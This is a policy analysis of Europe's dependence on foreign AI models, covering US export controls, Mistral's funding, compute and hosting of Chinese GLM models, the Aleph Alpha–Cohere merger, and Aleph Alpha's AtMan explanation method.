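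The suspension is much weaker evidence of how badly a withdrawal would hurt Europe. The order didn't single out Europeans, and Americans lost the models too. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly any company can have come to rely on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the company moved users to Opus 4.8. A ban on a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would probably do more harm. The June suspension also provides no evidence about the effects of a steep price rise.

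The shutdown's quick end is also mildly reassuring. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as costly for Anthropic and mentions critics who thought it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Both concerns give the US government reason to avoid a long ban, at least while its relations with allies are tolerable.

During those weeks, a European company mainly needed a second model good enough to carry on with. Opus 4.8 would usually have been enough, and if the order had covered every American model, a Mistral model or a downloaded Chinese one would have served for much of the work. The suspension is therefore strong evidence for keeping a fallback outside American control, but weaker evidence that the fallback has to match the best model in the world.

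### How long a downloaded model lasts

A letter from the US or Chinese government could not have stopped a downloaded model, like the one in the Frankfurt hospital, from running. Mensch's opponents rely on this, and expect Europe to use open models made by others in place of any it doesn't build.

But they can't count on the next version. The seven developers with stronger open models than Mistral's are all from China or the United States, so two governments could stop all seven. Mensch told Politico that he feared export controls from China as well as from the United States. Developers may also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons, since giving them away attracts users but makes it harder to charge them.

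There is no sign yet that the Chinese government plans to stop the releases. If it did, Europe would have more time to react than it had in June, because existing copies would still work, though they would become outdated. That might not matter for years in summarising patient records, but it could matter within months in cyber defence, as attackers moved on to newer models.

A government that waited for the supply to stop before starting a laboratory would probably not have a replacement in that time. Mistral, even with experienced founders, took three and a half years from its founding to reach Large 4. So Mensch is right that downloadable models only postpone the problem. But the sensible precaution, which costs less than matching Google every year, is to keep at least one capable European laboratory in business, with its staff, chips and customers, so that it can speed up if it has to.

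### What independence would cost

Two figures often cited in arguments about cost, €18 billion and €115 billion, are estimates of the cost of complying with the Cloud and AI Development Act, not of building a frontier model. The first is the European Commission's upper estimate, and the second comes from research that the technology lobby paid for. The law, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, would set four levels of sovereignty requirements for cloud services, and public bodies would choose a level for each service according to the risk. Agence Europe reported that only European companies could qualify for the highest level, and that American companies would struggle to reach the one below it because of the CLOUD Act.

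The €18 billion covers ten years, according to TechRadar's *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions*. Among other costs, the Commission's working document estimates €620 million to €4 billion over three years from 2030 for moving existing systems to new providers, and €170 million to €260 million for a shared public-sector cloud platform.

The €115 billion estimate comes from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank in Brussels, and covers 2027 to 2036. InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη θέλει τεχνολογική απεξάρτηση* (2026) breaks it down into €79.1 billion for moving applications and rewriting software, €34 billion for higher cloud prices and €1.9 billion for delayed digital projects. ECIPE assumed that a fifth of the affected computing work would fall under the two strictest levels, and that the rules would apply to a quarter of the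 cloud services that private companies in critical industries use.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta, funded the study. Amazon and Google sell the kind of cloud services that the law would exclude from some public contracts, and ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that CCIA wants exemptions for "trusted international partners". These interests are a reason to check the study's assumptions closely, though they don't make the figure wrong.

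Most of the total, about €80 billion, would fall on private companies, which the proposal doesn't yet bind. Article 31 only gives the Commission the power to extend the rules to sectors such as banking and energy. Without that €80 billion, the total is about €35 billion, roughly twice the Commission's upper estimate rather than six times. ECIPE's narrow scenario comes to almost the same amount, €35.6 billion, and its broadest comes to €233 billion. ECIPE doesn't present any of its three scenarios as a forecast, according to *Les Big Tech américains avertissent l'Europe*.

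The remaining disagreement is largely about how much work it takes to switch providers. ECIPE has a point, because a program built around one provider's databases and login system often has to be partly rebuilt before it can run elsewhere. But its study put no value on better security or resilience, so it can't show that the law's costs would exceed its benefits.

Critics of the study reply that dependence also costs money, since Europeans already pay American cloud companies billions every year, as Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe* reports. This reply is weak because European providers would charge for their services too, so only the difference in cost matters.

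The cost of building models is much less clear. In June the Commission estimated that autonomy in cloud, AI and semiconductors would take €320 billion of mostly private investment over ten years, according to Agence Europe. By November von der Leyen spoke of at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. Report.az's *Costa* (2026) says that this covers chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models, so most of it could go on things other than models. The most concrete item is a plan to spend about €30 billion of public and private money, ten times Mistral's record fundraising round, on seven very large computing centres called "AI gigafactories". Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the plan is behind schedule because member states disagree about the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

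Whether Europe can afford a good enough model depends on what the model is for. Large 4 is probably already good enough as a fallback for everyday office work and coding. Matching Gemini or Claude in every area would cost far more, and Mensch has not shown that Europe could do it even with the money.

His argument is therefore in tension with itself. Dependence is most dangerous in cyber defence, where a model must be close to the best to be good enough. A cheaper European model would be adequate for office work, but losing a foreign one would also do less harm there. Mistral's fairly good results in defensive cybersecurity reduce this problem but do not remove it.

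Together, the four claims support a European laboratory that can serve as a fallback, plus stronger models for a few security uses, but not yet an attempt to match the Americans at everything. This conclusion is closer to von der Leyen's position than Mensch's language suggests, though it goes beyond applications. Germany has set a higher goal of helping to establish at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030.

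### The Dublin meeting

EU leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Mensch spoke to them about competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke about the effects on society. Mensch said Europe had the technology and talent to take the lead and now needed speed, funding and close coordination, according to people around him quoted by AFP (*L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA*, Boursorama, 2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed and urged Europe to give its own companies "their first big contracts".

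A note prepared for the meeting listed Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software. It added that when European investors can't yet finance large, risky projects, investors from outside the EU often do, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). A European laboratory can therefore end up with foreign owners even if it no longer depends on foreign models.

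The leaders made no decisions on frontier models at the meeting, which was not meant for immediate decisions. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, concluded that Europe needed substantial extra funding to catch up with its competitors. He expected the next long-term EU budget to be decisive, especially its new European Competitiveness Fund. Von der Leyen called for faster adoption of AI and promised an "ambitious" financing proposal for the leaders' next summit, at the end of November.

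Her €500 billion included advanced models, though two months earlier she had said that Europe could profit without building the leading ones. The leaders wanted both wider use of AI and European models, but did not decide how to divide the money between the two. They agreed to discuss the subject again on 5 February 2027.

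## Mistral's partnerships and what remains under its control

A European laboratory is only useful as a fallback if it can keep working when foreign suppliers cut it off. Mistral is the obvious candidate, but it depends on one American company for the chips it trains on, and its many other partners do little to reduce that dependence. It also sells its models through American cloud providers and has taken money from American and South Korean investors. It still controls its training and some of its data centres.

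### The main agreements

In February 2024, ten months after Mistral's founding, Microsoft invested €15 million in the company and began offering its newest model on the Azure cloud, according to The Verge's *Microsoft’s Mistral deal beefs up Azure without spurning OpenAI*. ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* reported that Mistral gained access to Azure's computing infrastructure and Microsoft's customers worldwide. Mistral had little infrastructure and few customers of its own. Microsoft gained another AI developer for Azure, where its main AI partner was OpenAI.

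Nvidia supplies chips to Mistral and owns shares in it. It took part in the funding rounds of 2025 and 2026, though Mistral's announcement of the 2026 round doesn't include the amount each investor paid. A chip company has a good reason to fund its customers, because some of the money comes back as orders. Le Café du Geek reports that Nvidia also offers Large 4 through its own services. Nvidia's stake in Mistral gives it a reason to keep supplying the company, but it would still have to comply with an American export ban.

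In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, nearly 90 times what Microsoft had paid, for an 11% stake. The round raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected better products for ASML's customers and possibly joint research. ASML has since used Mistral's technology in its production processes.

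Mistral had needed Microsoft's machines in 2024, but by July 2026 the relationship had partly reversed. Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, Dastin reported for Reuters in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Under the deal, Azure customers can develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) said in a joint press release that the expansion would use thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and that customers could run Mistral's models with no outside connection through Azure Local, Microsoft's system for a customer's own premises. Microsoft took no new stake, and Mensch declined to give details of the agreement.

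Mistral announced its €3 billion funding round on 8 September 2026. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* says Samsung Electronics led the round. The co-leads were PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European Commission, Novo Holdings and Santander, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the investment firm Advent and funds run by BlackRock invested for the first time. Microsoft did not take part, Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*).

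It is unclear what Samsung gets besides shares. Mensch said the agreement "opens the door for further collaboration", according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said Large 4 could design computer chips, but he wouldn't say whether Mistral was working on any with Samsung, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

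Other partners bring customers or regional access. In August 2026 Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, to develop models that work well in Arabic. A Deutsche Telekom subsidiary invested €100 million in Mistral in November as a first step towards jointly selling AI to German companies and public bodies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an französischem KI-Entwickler Mistral AI* (2026). Mistral also works with Helsing on military AI.

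### Control, layer by layer

A partner's power over Mistral depends on what it could withhold and how quickly Mistral could get it elsewhere. The replacement times below are rough estimates, because the notice periods in these contracts aren't public.

| Layer | Who controls it | What they could withhold | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, under US export law | New chips, spare parts, software support | A year or more for another American make; many years for a European equivalent |
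| Data centres | Mistral, with outside builders and lenders | Construction, maintenance, credit | More than a year |
| Energy | Electricity suppliers and grid operators, mainly in France and Sweden | Power, new grid connections | Months for a supplier; years for a connection |
| Training | Mistral | Staff could leave with their knowledge | About two months to repeat a run; longer to rebuild a team |
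| Hosting | Mistral, and clouds such as Microsoft's | Access for their own customers | Days to months |
| Ownership | The founders and a wide group of investors | Money for the next round | About a year |
| Customers | More than 125 large companies, plus Microsoft as a buyer of capacity | Revenue | Months for one company; perhaps years for Microsoft |

Some evidence supports the estimate for data centres. Mistral announced its ASML-led funding round in September 2025, but the computing capacity it bought with that money was due to be fully running only between late October 2026 and early 2027, according to Journal du Net's *Des revenus et des compétences* (2026). Even with the money in hand, Mistral faced a wait of at least 13 months. If it lost a large site, it would probably wait about as long for a new one.

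According to Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, Mistral launched its cloud, Mistral Compute, with the data-centre company Fluidstack and bought Koyeb, whose software puts applications online. It also borrowed $830 million for a site near Paris, which gives lenders a claim on the company whether or not it attracts enough customers.

Training is the part of its work that Mistral controls most. It trained Large 4 in its own data centres, using the same training software that it sells to customers. No partner could take away its knowledge of how to train models, though a richer laboratory could hire the people who have it.

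Mistral's control over hosting varies. For Large 4, it promises a European service that it runs entirely itself, under European law and independently of other digital service providers. A company that reaches Mistral's French machines through Azure has a weaker guarantee, because Microsoft is still involved. Microsoft has admitted that it couldn't guarantee real sovereignty if American authorities demanded the data, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). A disconnected Azure Local system is safer because Microsoft can't access it, but it would still need updates.

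No investor bought control of Mistral in either of the last two rounds. If all the money went into new shares, the September 2026 investors together received at most about 14% of the company (€3 billion out of €21 billion), and the September 2025 investors received about 14.5%. But the founders' stakes shrink with each round. A shareholder who bought nothing in either round has kept only about 73% of their original share, and catching up with American companies will take more rounds. Share sizes also don't show who can veto a sale or who has a seat on the board.

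A stock market listing would open Mistral's ownership further, even on a European exchange, because foreign investors can buy shares there too. According to Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron ?* (2026), Mensch said on 17 November that Mistral was preparing a listing, though not for that year, and that Europe was the natural place for it because most of Mistral's investors were there.

Microsoft stands out among Mistral's customers. Mistral expects about $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. If Microsoft's agreement were worth $3 billion over five years, which is only an assumption, it would bring Mistral $600 million a year. Mistral would then find it hard to refuse Microsoft's requests, even if Microsoft owned hardly any of its shares.

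### The plan for one gigawatt

Mistral's programme of 11 August 2026 deals with the shortage of computing capacity, partly through the regional hosting described earlier. Customers can also pay 1.75 times the standard price for guaranteed 99.5% uptime, ServerNews reports. That still allows about 44 hours of interruption a year, which might be fine for a design office but not for an emergency service.

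The more ambitious part is a coalition of companies that commit to buying computing capacity for several years, in what Mistral calls European Compute Units. A manufacturer might, for example, promise to spend €20 million a year for five years. Mistral could then build new capacity knowing it had paying customers, and the manufacturer could use its units for training, running models or other services as its needs change. The chief executives of ASML and the travel-technology company Amadeus praised the plan in Mistral's announcement.

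Multi-year commitments from customers make sense for Mistral, because a data centre costs a lot before it earns anything. But a company that wants to leave an American cloud would be replacing one dependence with another, this time on a three-year-old French supplier. If Mistral's machines fell behind, the customer would still be paying for them.

Mistral aims to have up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips, over 130 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including a share of the building and equipment, they would cost $20 billion, or about €17 billion. That is nearly six times the September funding round, which also has to pay for research and expansion abroad.

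Only a small part of the gigawatt exists so far. Mistral has built the data centres where it trained Large 4 and hosts its models, but in August its total capacity was below 200 megawatts, according to ServerNews. It expected to reach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027.

More computing capacity is at least partly financed. The $830 million loan is for the site near Paris, and Mistral has committed €1.2 billion to a data centre project in Sweden, its first outside France. Microsoft's agreement should also pay for some of the new capacity, but Microsoft will use some of it, so not all of those chips will be available to train Mistral's next model.

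The remaining capacity has only been announced. Going from 200 megawatts to a gigawatt would require a fivefold increase in about three years, and Mistral hasn't said how much its coalition has committed. Its use of HUMAIN's data centres is even less certain, because Mistral has said only that it will explore the option. Those data centres also wouldn't add to capacity in Europe.

Mensch's forecast also fits badly with the gigawatt target. The Paypers reported in September that he expected the capacity Mistral owns to roughly double over the next five years. Doubling less than 200 megawatts gives less than 400. Both figures can be right if Mistral plans to rent most of the gigawatt from other data-centre owners, but it would then control less of it than the word "own" suggests. Until the contracts appear, 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 is a better basis for judging Mistral's independence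 than the gigawatt.

### Hosting a Chinese model

Mistral has hosted GLM-5.2, the first model from another developer on its platform, since August 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, so Mistral needed no special permission. Journal du Net reported that some people in the French technology industry called the hosting a betrayal of Mistral's promise of sovereignty.

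Mistral didn't explain why it chose GLM, as Xataka's *Mistral quiere ser el campeón europeo de la IA* pointed out. Journal du Net gives the plausible explanation that Large 4 wasn't ready and customers wanted a strong model in the meantime. Hosting GLM brought in steady revenue and let Mistral's engineers practise running a very large model for many customers at once. Stock has since said that Large 4 will become the default in all of Mistral's products, with GLM still available as an option.

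Hosting GLM in Europe, like running the Frankfurt hospital's copy, supports sovereignty over data and operation but gives up ownership, and it does not affect the supply of chips. Marc Trilling of the consultancy Saegus told Journal du Net that France's largest companies care less about where a model was made than about where it runs. Customers also keep some control over the model, because they can download the same weights and leave if Mistral raises its prices.

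Mistral has said little about checking Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Mistral's customer documentation page, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), states that the company serves the model "without Mistral modifications" and mentions no safety or security tests. Mistral may have tested the model without publishing the results, and it could put filters around the model without changing it, but the page tells customers only that the weights are unmodified.

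The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and publicly reported that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested for comparison. GLM seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. This mixed result makes simple bias less likely, though an American agency might be inclined to judge a Chinese model harshly. Mistral could have responded to the findings in its documentation, for example by saying which requests it blocks.

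Hosting a Chinese model on a server in France also doesn't solve the problem of political content. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* reports that the China Media Project found developers struggled to remove the official narratives trained into the Chinese models they built on. This hardly matters to a company that uses GLM to write software, but it could matter a great deal to a foreign ministry that asks for a summary of events in Taiwan.

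Mensch said in September that hosting Chinese models creates no significant dependence, because the data stays in Mistral's systems, but he warned against counting on future versions. Mistral marked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as outdated on 29 September, less than two months after introducing it, and directed new users to GLM-5.3.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of that newer version by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also changed the licence, which now requires some very large companies to ask for authorisation, though noze's *GLM-5.3* calculates that this affects no European company of normal size. These decisions did Mistral's customers little harm, but nobody in Europe had a say in them.

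The Chinese government could do more harm. In July, Lingua Sinica cited a Reuters report that officials had invited AI companies, including Zhipu, to discuss limits on overseas access to their models. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 after those meetings, but the talks make the supply of Chinese models look less secure. A customer on Mistral's platform could move to Large 4, but would lose some general capability.

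### Whether many partners give more freedom than one

Mistral promises that its customers won't depend on "a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". It has chosen its own partners with a similar aim. Emmanuel Macron said the Samsung round reflected a French and South Korean aim to build a "third way" in AI, according to 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026).

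Having several partners makes Mistral less dependent on any one of them, provided they can replace each other. Mistral sells its models through three large American clouds. If each had a 10% chance of dropping Mistral in a given year, for its own commercial reasons, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But an order from Washington could cover all three at once, and three clouds protect Mistral from that little better than one would.

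Partners that supply different things can add risk. Mistral needs chips, buildings, electricity, money and customers, and a second investor doesn't help if the chips don't arrive. If each of these five had an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one failed would be nearly 10%. The number of partners in a funding announcement is therefore a poor measure of the company's independence.

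Mistral depends least on any single partner for funding. It has investors in Europe, Asia and North America, and if one refused to join the next round, others could probably take its place. It is also fairly independent in distribution, since it can host its models itself and customers can download them. Its dependence on GLM is milder than one might expect, because it already has GLM's weights and can offer its own model instead.

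Mistral trains its models on Nvidia processors, and neither ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, nor Samsung, which makes chips, sells a replacement. If the United States banned the sale of these processors to Europe, Mistral could still train models of about Large 4's size on the chips it has, probably for several years. That would be enough for a fallback, though the models would fall further behind. The same ban would cover chips from other American companies, and buying Chinese chips would make Mistral dependent on Beijing.

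## Aleph Alpha, from German language models to a merger with Cohere

Aleph Alpha was training large language models in Heidelberg before Mistral existed, and German media presented it as Europe's answer to OpenAI. It gave up trying to fill that role in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to become part of Cohere, a larger developer from Toronto. The German government supports the deal and is trying to secure by contract some of the influence it would usually have over a domestic company.

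### Why Aleph Alpha left the frontier

Aleph Alpha released its main models, the Luminous family, in 2022. They worked in five European languages, including German, and the largest had about 70 billion weights. In early 2023 the company published benchmark results in which the largest model scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. This was good engineering for a small company, but OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 only weeks later.

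In late 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a financing round of more than $500 million, backed by the Schwarz Group, Bosch, SAP and the American computer maker HPE. The sum included research, business and licensing commitments as well as equity, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha shortly after the German startup ousted its original founder*. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts Aleph Alpha's total venture funding at about $126 million. If that figure is complete, equity made up at most a quarter of the 2023 round.

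The difference matters because a company can spend equity funding on whatever it needs most, such as chips or researchers. A research grant usually pays for a particular project, and a licensing commitment brings in money only if the company has something to license. Sales couldn't make up the shortfall either. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that Aleph Alpha's revenue was below €1 million in 2023, the last year for which it has published accounts.

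In September 2024 the company turned to PhariaAI, a platform it described as an operating system for generative AI. Customers could plug other developers' models into it. Jonas Andrulis, the founder and chief executive, argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. His argument was reasonable, because by then customers could download a model from Meta for free and run it on their own servers, while Aleph Alpha would have had to spend heavily on training to match it.

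A ministry could use such a platform to search its files, pass the relevant pages to a model and control which officials see the answer. It could later replace the model without rebuilding the rest. This makes the ministry less dependent on any one model developer, but it still needs somebody to keep making good models, and it now also depends on the company behind the platform.

### The Schwarz Group and the departure of Andrulis

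The Schwarz Group owned about a fifth of Aleph Alpha and gained increasing influence over its strategy and staff. Reto Spoerri, who had run the online business of Schwarz's supermarket chain Lidl, became co-chief executive alongside Andrulis in August 2025. By October Andrulis had stepped down, and the company offered him a seat on its advisory board. Ilhan Scheer, previously its chief growth officer, became co-chief executive alongside Spoerri. Aleph Alpha cut around 50 jobs in early 2026, and Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that he had left for good.

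The NZZ reported that the company had pushed Andrulis out. He declined to comment on Schwarz's influence, so the evidence that Schwarz played a part in his departure is mostly the order of events. A fifth of the shares doesn't give an owner control, but one that can also provide computing capacity and lead the next funding round has more influence than its votes alone would give it.

Schwarz also has a business reason to care what Aleph Alpha does. Marchandon reports that Schwarz is investing between €11 billion and €13 billion in a German data-centre campus for up to 100,000 AI chips, about 26 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. Schwarz needs customers to fill it. Aleph Alpha had hardly any revenue in 2023 and could not bring many, whereas Cohere had annual recurring revenue of $240 million in 2025.

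### The terms of the merger

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to merge on 24 April 2026 and signed a binding agreement on 16 September. The combined company will use the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. It will employ more than 1,000 people, about 200 of them from Aleph Alpha. Scheer will become chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, who co-founded Aleph Alpha, will become chief research officer.

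The companies call this a merger, but a source familiar with the deal told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI*). The reported terms support the source's account. Krone's *Deutsch-kanadische Fusion für souveräne KI-Tools* reports that Aleph Alpha's shareholders will receive one Cohere share for every nine of their own, and that the Handelsblatt newspaper expected Cohere's side to hold 90% of the combined company.

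Press reports in April valued the combined company at around $20 billion. On a 90–10 split, Aleph Alpha's part would be worth about $2 billion and Cohere's about $18 billion, more than two and a half times investors' valuation of Cohere in September 2025. Most of the increase therefore reflects hopes for Cohere and for the sovereign AI market. The companies' announcement on the Schwarz Digits website, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, cites a McKinsey forecast that sovereign needs will account for nearly $600 billion of annual spending on AI services. Sellers have an interest in quoting such a forecast, and it is not evidence that customers will choose Cohere.

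Schwarz promised €500 million in "structured financing" for Cohere's next funding round, and its cloud service, STACKIT, will host Cohere's systems. The terms are not public, so the financing may not consist of ordinary shares. In October Cohere announced that the round would raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars. The German article *Cohere*, in Digital Magazin, cites a valuation equal to about €23.9 billion. At that valuation, €500 million in ordinary shares would give Schwarz about 2% of the company, in addition to about 2% from its old stake in Aleph Alpha. Schwarz will probably influence the merged company more by running the cloud than by voting its shares.

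The Canadian and German governments backed the deal from the start. Their digital ministers had signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Germany also plans to be an anchor customer, but it has so far approved a payment of one euro, while Canada has put about €1 billion into the latest funding round.

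That may change, as the German government is considering a larger stake. Its 2027 budget contains a secret €4 billion item for buying stakes in companies, which earlier reports linked to the uranium-enrichment firm Urenco. According to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, parliamentary sources told Der Spiegel that some of the money could go to Cohere.

In mid-November 2026, BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) reported that the merger was in "the final stages of completion". Neither company had announced the closing by the end of that month.

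### What the safeguards are known to contain

In the opening line of their September press release, Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) promise "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty." Later they write only that their structure includes safeguards and oversight mechanisms that strengthen control, accountability and compliance in both countries. They don't explain who the overseers will be, what they could forbid or what would happen if Cohere ignored them.

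The German version of the release, *Cohere und Aleph Alpha unterzeichnen Vereinbarung und schaffen die erste transatlantische souveräne KI-Lösung* (2026), uses "Governance-Garantien" (governance guarantees) where the English version uses "safeguards". A spokesman for Germany's digital ministry used the same word in November to describe what the state would receive with its one-euro stake, so the September promise and the state's special rights are probably at least partly the same. The ministry has disclosed the company's pledges on competitiveness, jobs, research and investment in Germany, but not the special rights.

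The ministry has chosen to publicise jobs, but Germany's independence from foreign control depends much more on whether its special rights include a veto over a change of ownership, and on whether it could use that veto without Canada's agreement. If an American technology company offered to buy Cohere in 2029 and promised to keep every job in Heidelberg and Berlin, a veto would let the German government refuse. If the rights cover only jobs and investment, the buyer would already have met the conditions, and Germany's supplier would become American.

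### Whether a Canadian parent can be sovereign for Germany

How much control a German state office has over its data will depend on where it runs the merged company's models. Cohere offers installations on a customer's own premises, including ones with no outside connection, and the records then stay with the office, as they do in the Frankfurt hospital. On STACKIT, a German company would hold the records. If the office sends its requests to a service that Cohere runs itself, Cohere will hold the records, and a Canadian court might be able to order their release.

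American law could reach them too. The September release lists San Francisco as one of Cohere's current headquarters, alongside Toronto and Germany. A headquarters there makes it hard for Cohere to argue that the CLOUD Act doesn't apply to it. The companies promise to respect Canadian and German law, but that doesn't exempt them from American orders. Riehl suggests that Cohere appeals to customers who don't want an AI provider under American or Chinese jurisdiction. Those customers should ask for an installation that Cohere can't access.

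The prospects for continued operation are good. François Chadwick, Cohere's finance chief, said in April that the company would commit to using European infrastructure, and Cohere designs its technology to work without the large American cloud companies. An office with its own installation can keep the model running during a dispute with Cohere or the US government, but it may stop receiving updates. The US government would also find it harder to cut off a Canadian company's models than it did Anthropic's in June, though Cohere's San Francisco office gives it some leverage.

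Control over the model depends on the licence. Marchandon describes Cohere's Command models as open source, but up to 2025 Cohere usually published their weights for non-commercial use only and sold other rights separately. A publicly owned company such as a municipal utility may therefore need a contract even to use a copy it has downloaded. Germany keeps a research centre and the people who know how to train models, which would be useful if Cohere changed course.

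Germany loses most in ownership. If Handelsblatt's figure is right, Aleph Alpha's shareholders, who include several large German companies, will exchange full ownership of a small developer for a tenth of a larger one. The German state's special rights may make up for some of this. As for supply, STACKIT can replace an American cloud but not the American chips inside it, and Cohere's existing investors include the chip designers Nvidia and AMD.

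So a Canadian-owned Cohere can offer Germany a largely sovereign service in data and operation, as long as the customer insists on the right kind of installation. It cannot offer sovereignty in ownership unless Germany's undisclosed rights are unusually strong. An independent Aleph Alpha would have done better on ownership, but with so little revenue it might not have survived to keep supplying German offices.

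### How AtMan explains an answer

Aleph Alpha's best-known contribution to safety is a method for showing which parts of a text led a model to its answer. A team led by Björn Deiseroth and including Weinbach published it in 2023 as AtMan, short for attention manipulation. The company built it into its service so an official could see which passages of a document had most influenced a reply.

Language models of the usual type work out how much attention to pay to each earlier token when they produce the next one. AtMan interferes with this. It takes one token of the input, turns down the attention that the model pays to it in every layer, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. It then restores that token and does the same with the next. The influence of a token is

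influence = log(probability of the answer before / probability after).

Suppose a benefits office asks a model whether a family qualifies for housing support, and the model gives the answer "no" a probability of 0.80. If the software reduces the model's attention to the family's income, the probability falls to 0.20, so the income has an influence of log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. If it instead reduces attention to the street name, the probability falls only to 0.78, an influence of about 0.03. The software would colour the income strongly and the street name barely, showing a caseworker that the decision depended mainly on income.

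With images, AtMan also turns down the attention paid to patches that the model represents similarly to the hidden one. Hiding only one small patch of a dog, for example, would change little, because the neighbouring patches carry the same information.

Deiseroth's team tested the method on questions about Wikipedia passages, where people had marked the words containing the answer, and on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. AtMan matched or beat most of the older methods. Many of these work backwards through the model's calculations and need a lot of extra memory, whereas AtMan needs hardly any more than the model itself uses. But AtMan takes more time, because it has to run the model again for each part of the input it checks.

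These tests show that AtMan often highlights what a person would consider relevant. They are weaker evidence that it shows what the model relied on, since a model can reach the right answer for an odd reason. AtMan can also miss the importance of a passage when another says the same thing, because the model can use one when the method suppresses the other. It also can't trace an answer to the training data. If the model uses a rule learned in training instead of the document, AtMan may show that nothing in the document mattered much, but not where the rule came from.

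Above all, the caseworker can't tell from such an explanation whether the answer is right. If parliament raised the income limit last year but the office's files still contain the old one, AtMan will highlight the old limit, and the family will still lose its housing support. The highlighting gives the caseworker a better chance of noticing the mistake, but only if she knows the law and has time to check.

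More recently, Aleph Alpha has worked on preventing answers that go beyond their source documents. Deutscher mentions its new approach for systems that retrieve documents before answering. During training, one program gives the model helpful evidence and another gives it misleading evidence, and the model learns to answer only when the evidence is good enough. This could reduce invented answers, but it would not help with the outdated income limit, because that limit is in the files.

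AtMan requires access to the model's internals, so customers can run it themselves only if they have the weights. Those who can only send requests to a closed model need the developer to offer the function. This is one of the clearer cases where control over a model also makes it safer to use.

### The documentation for Pharia

In August 2024, shortly before its change of strategy, Aleph Alpha published two versions of a model called Pharia-1-LLM-7B for research and education. One followed instructions closely, and the other had additional training to avoid harmful answers. Their model card describes the training data, intended and unintended uses, test results and known weaknesses. Aleph Alpha stressed that it had selected the data to comply with European copyright and data protection law.

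A public office can use such a document to justify buying a model or defend a decision in court. It is much less useful for judging whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company. That emphasis was reasonable for Pharia, a model with 7 billion weights that Aleph Alpha trained on about 7.7 trillion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, roughly a thirtieth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Much stronger open models were also already available to anyone with bad intentions.

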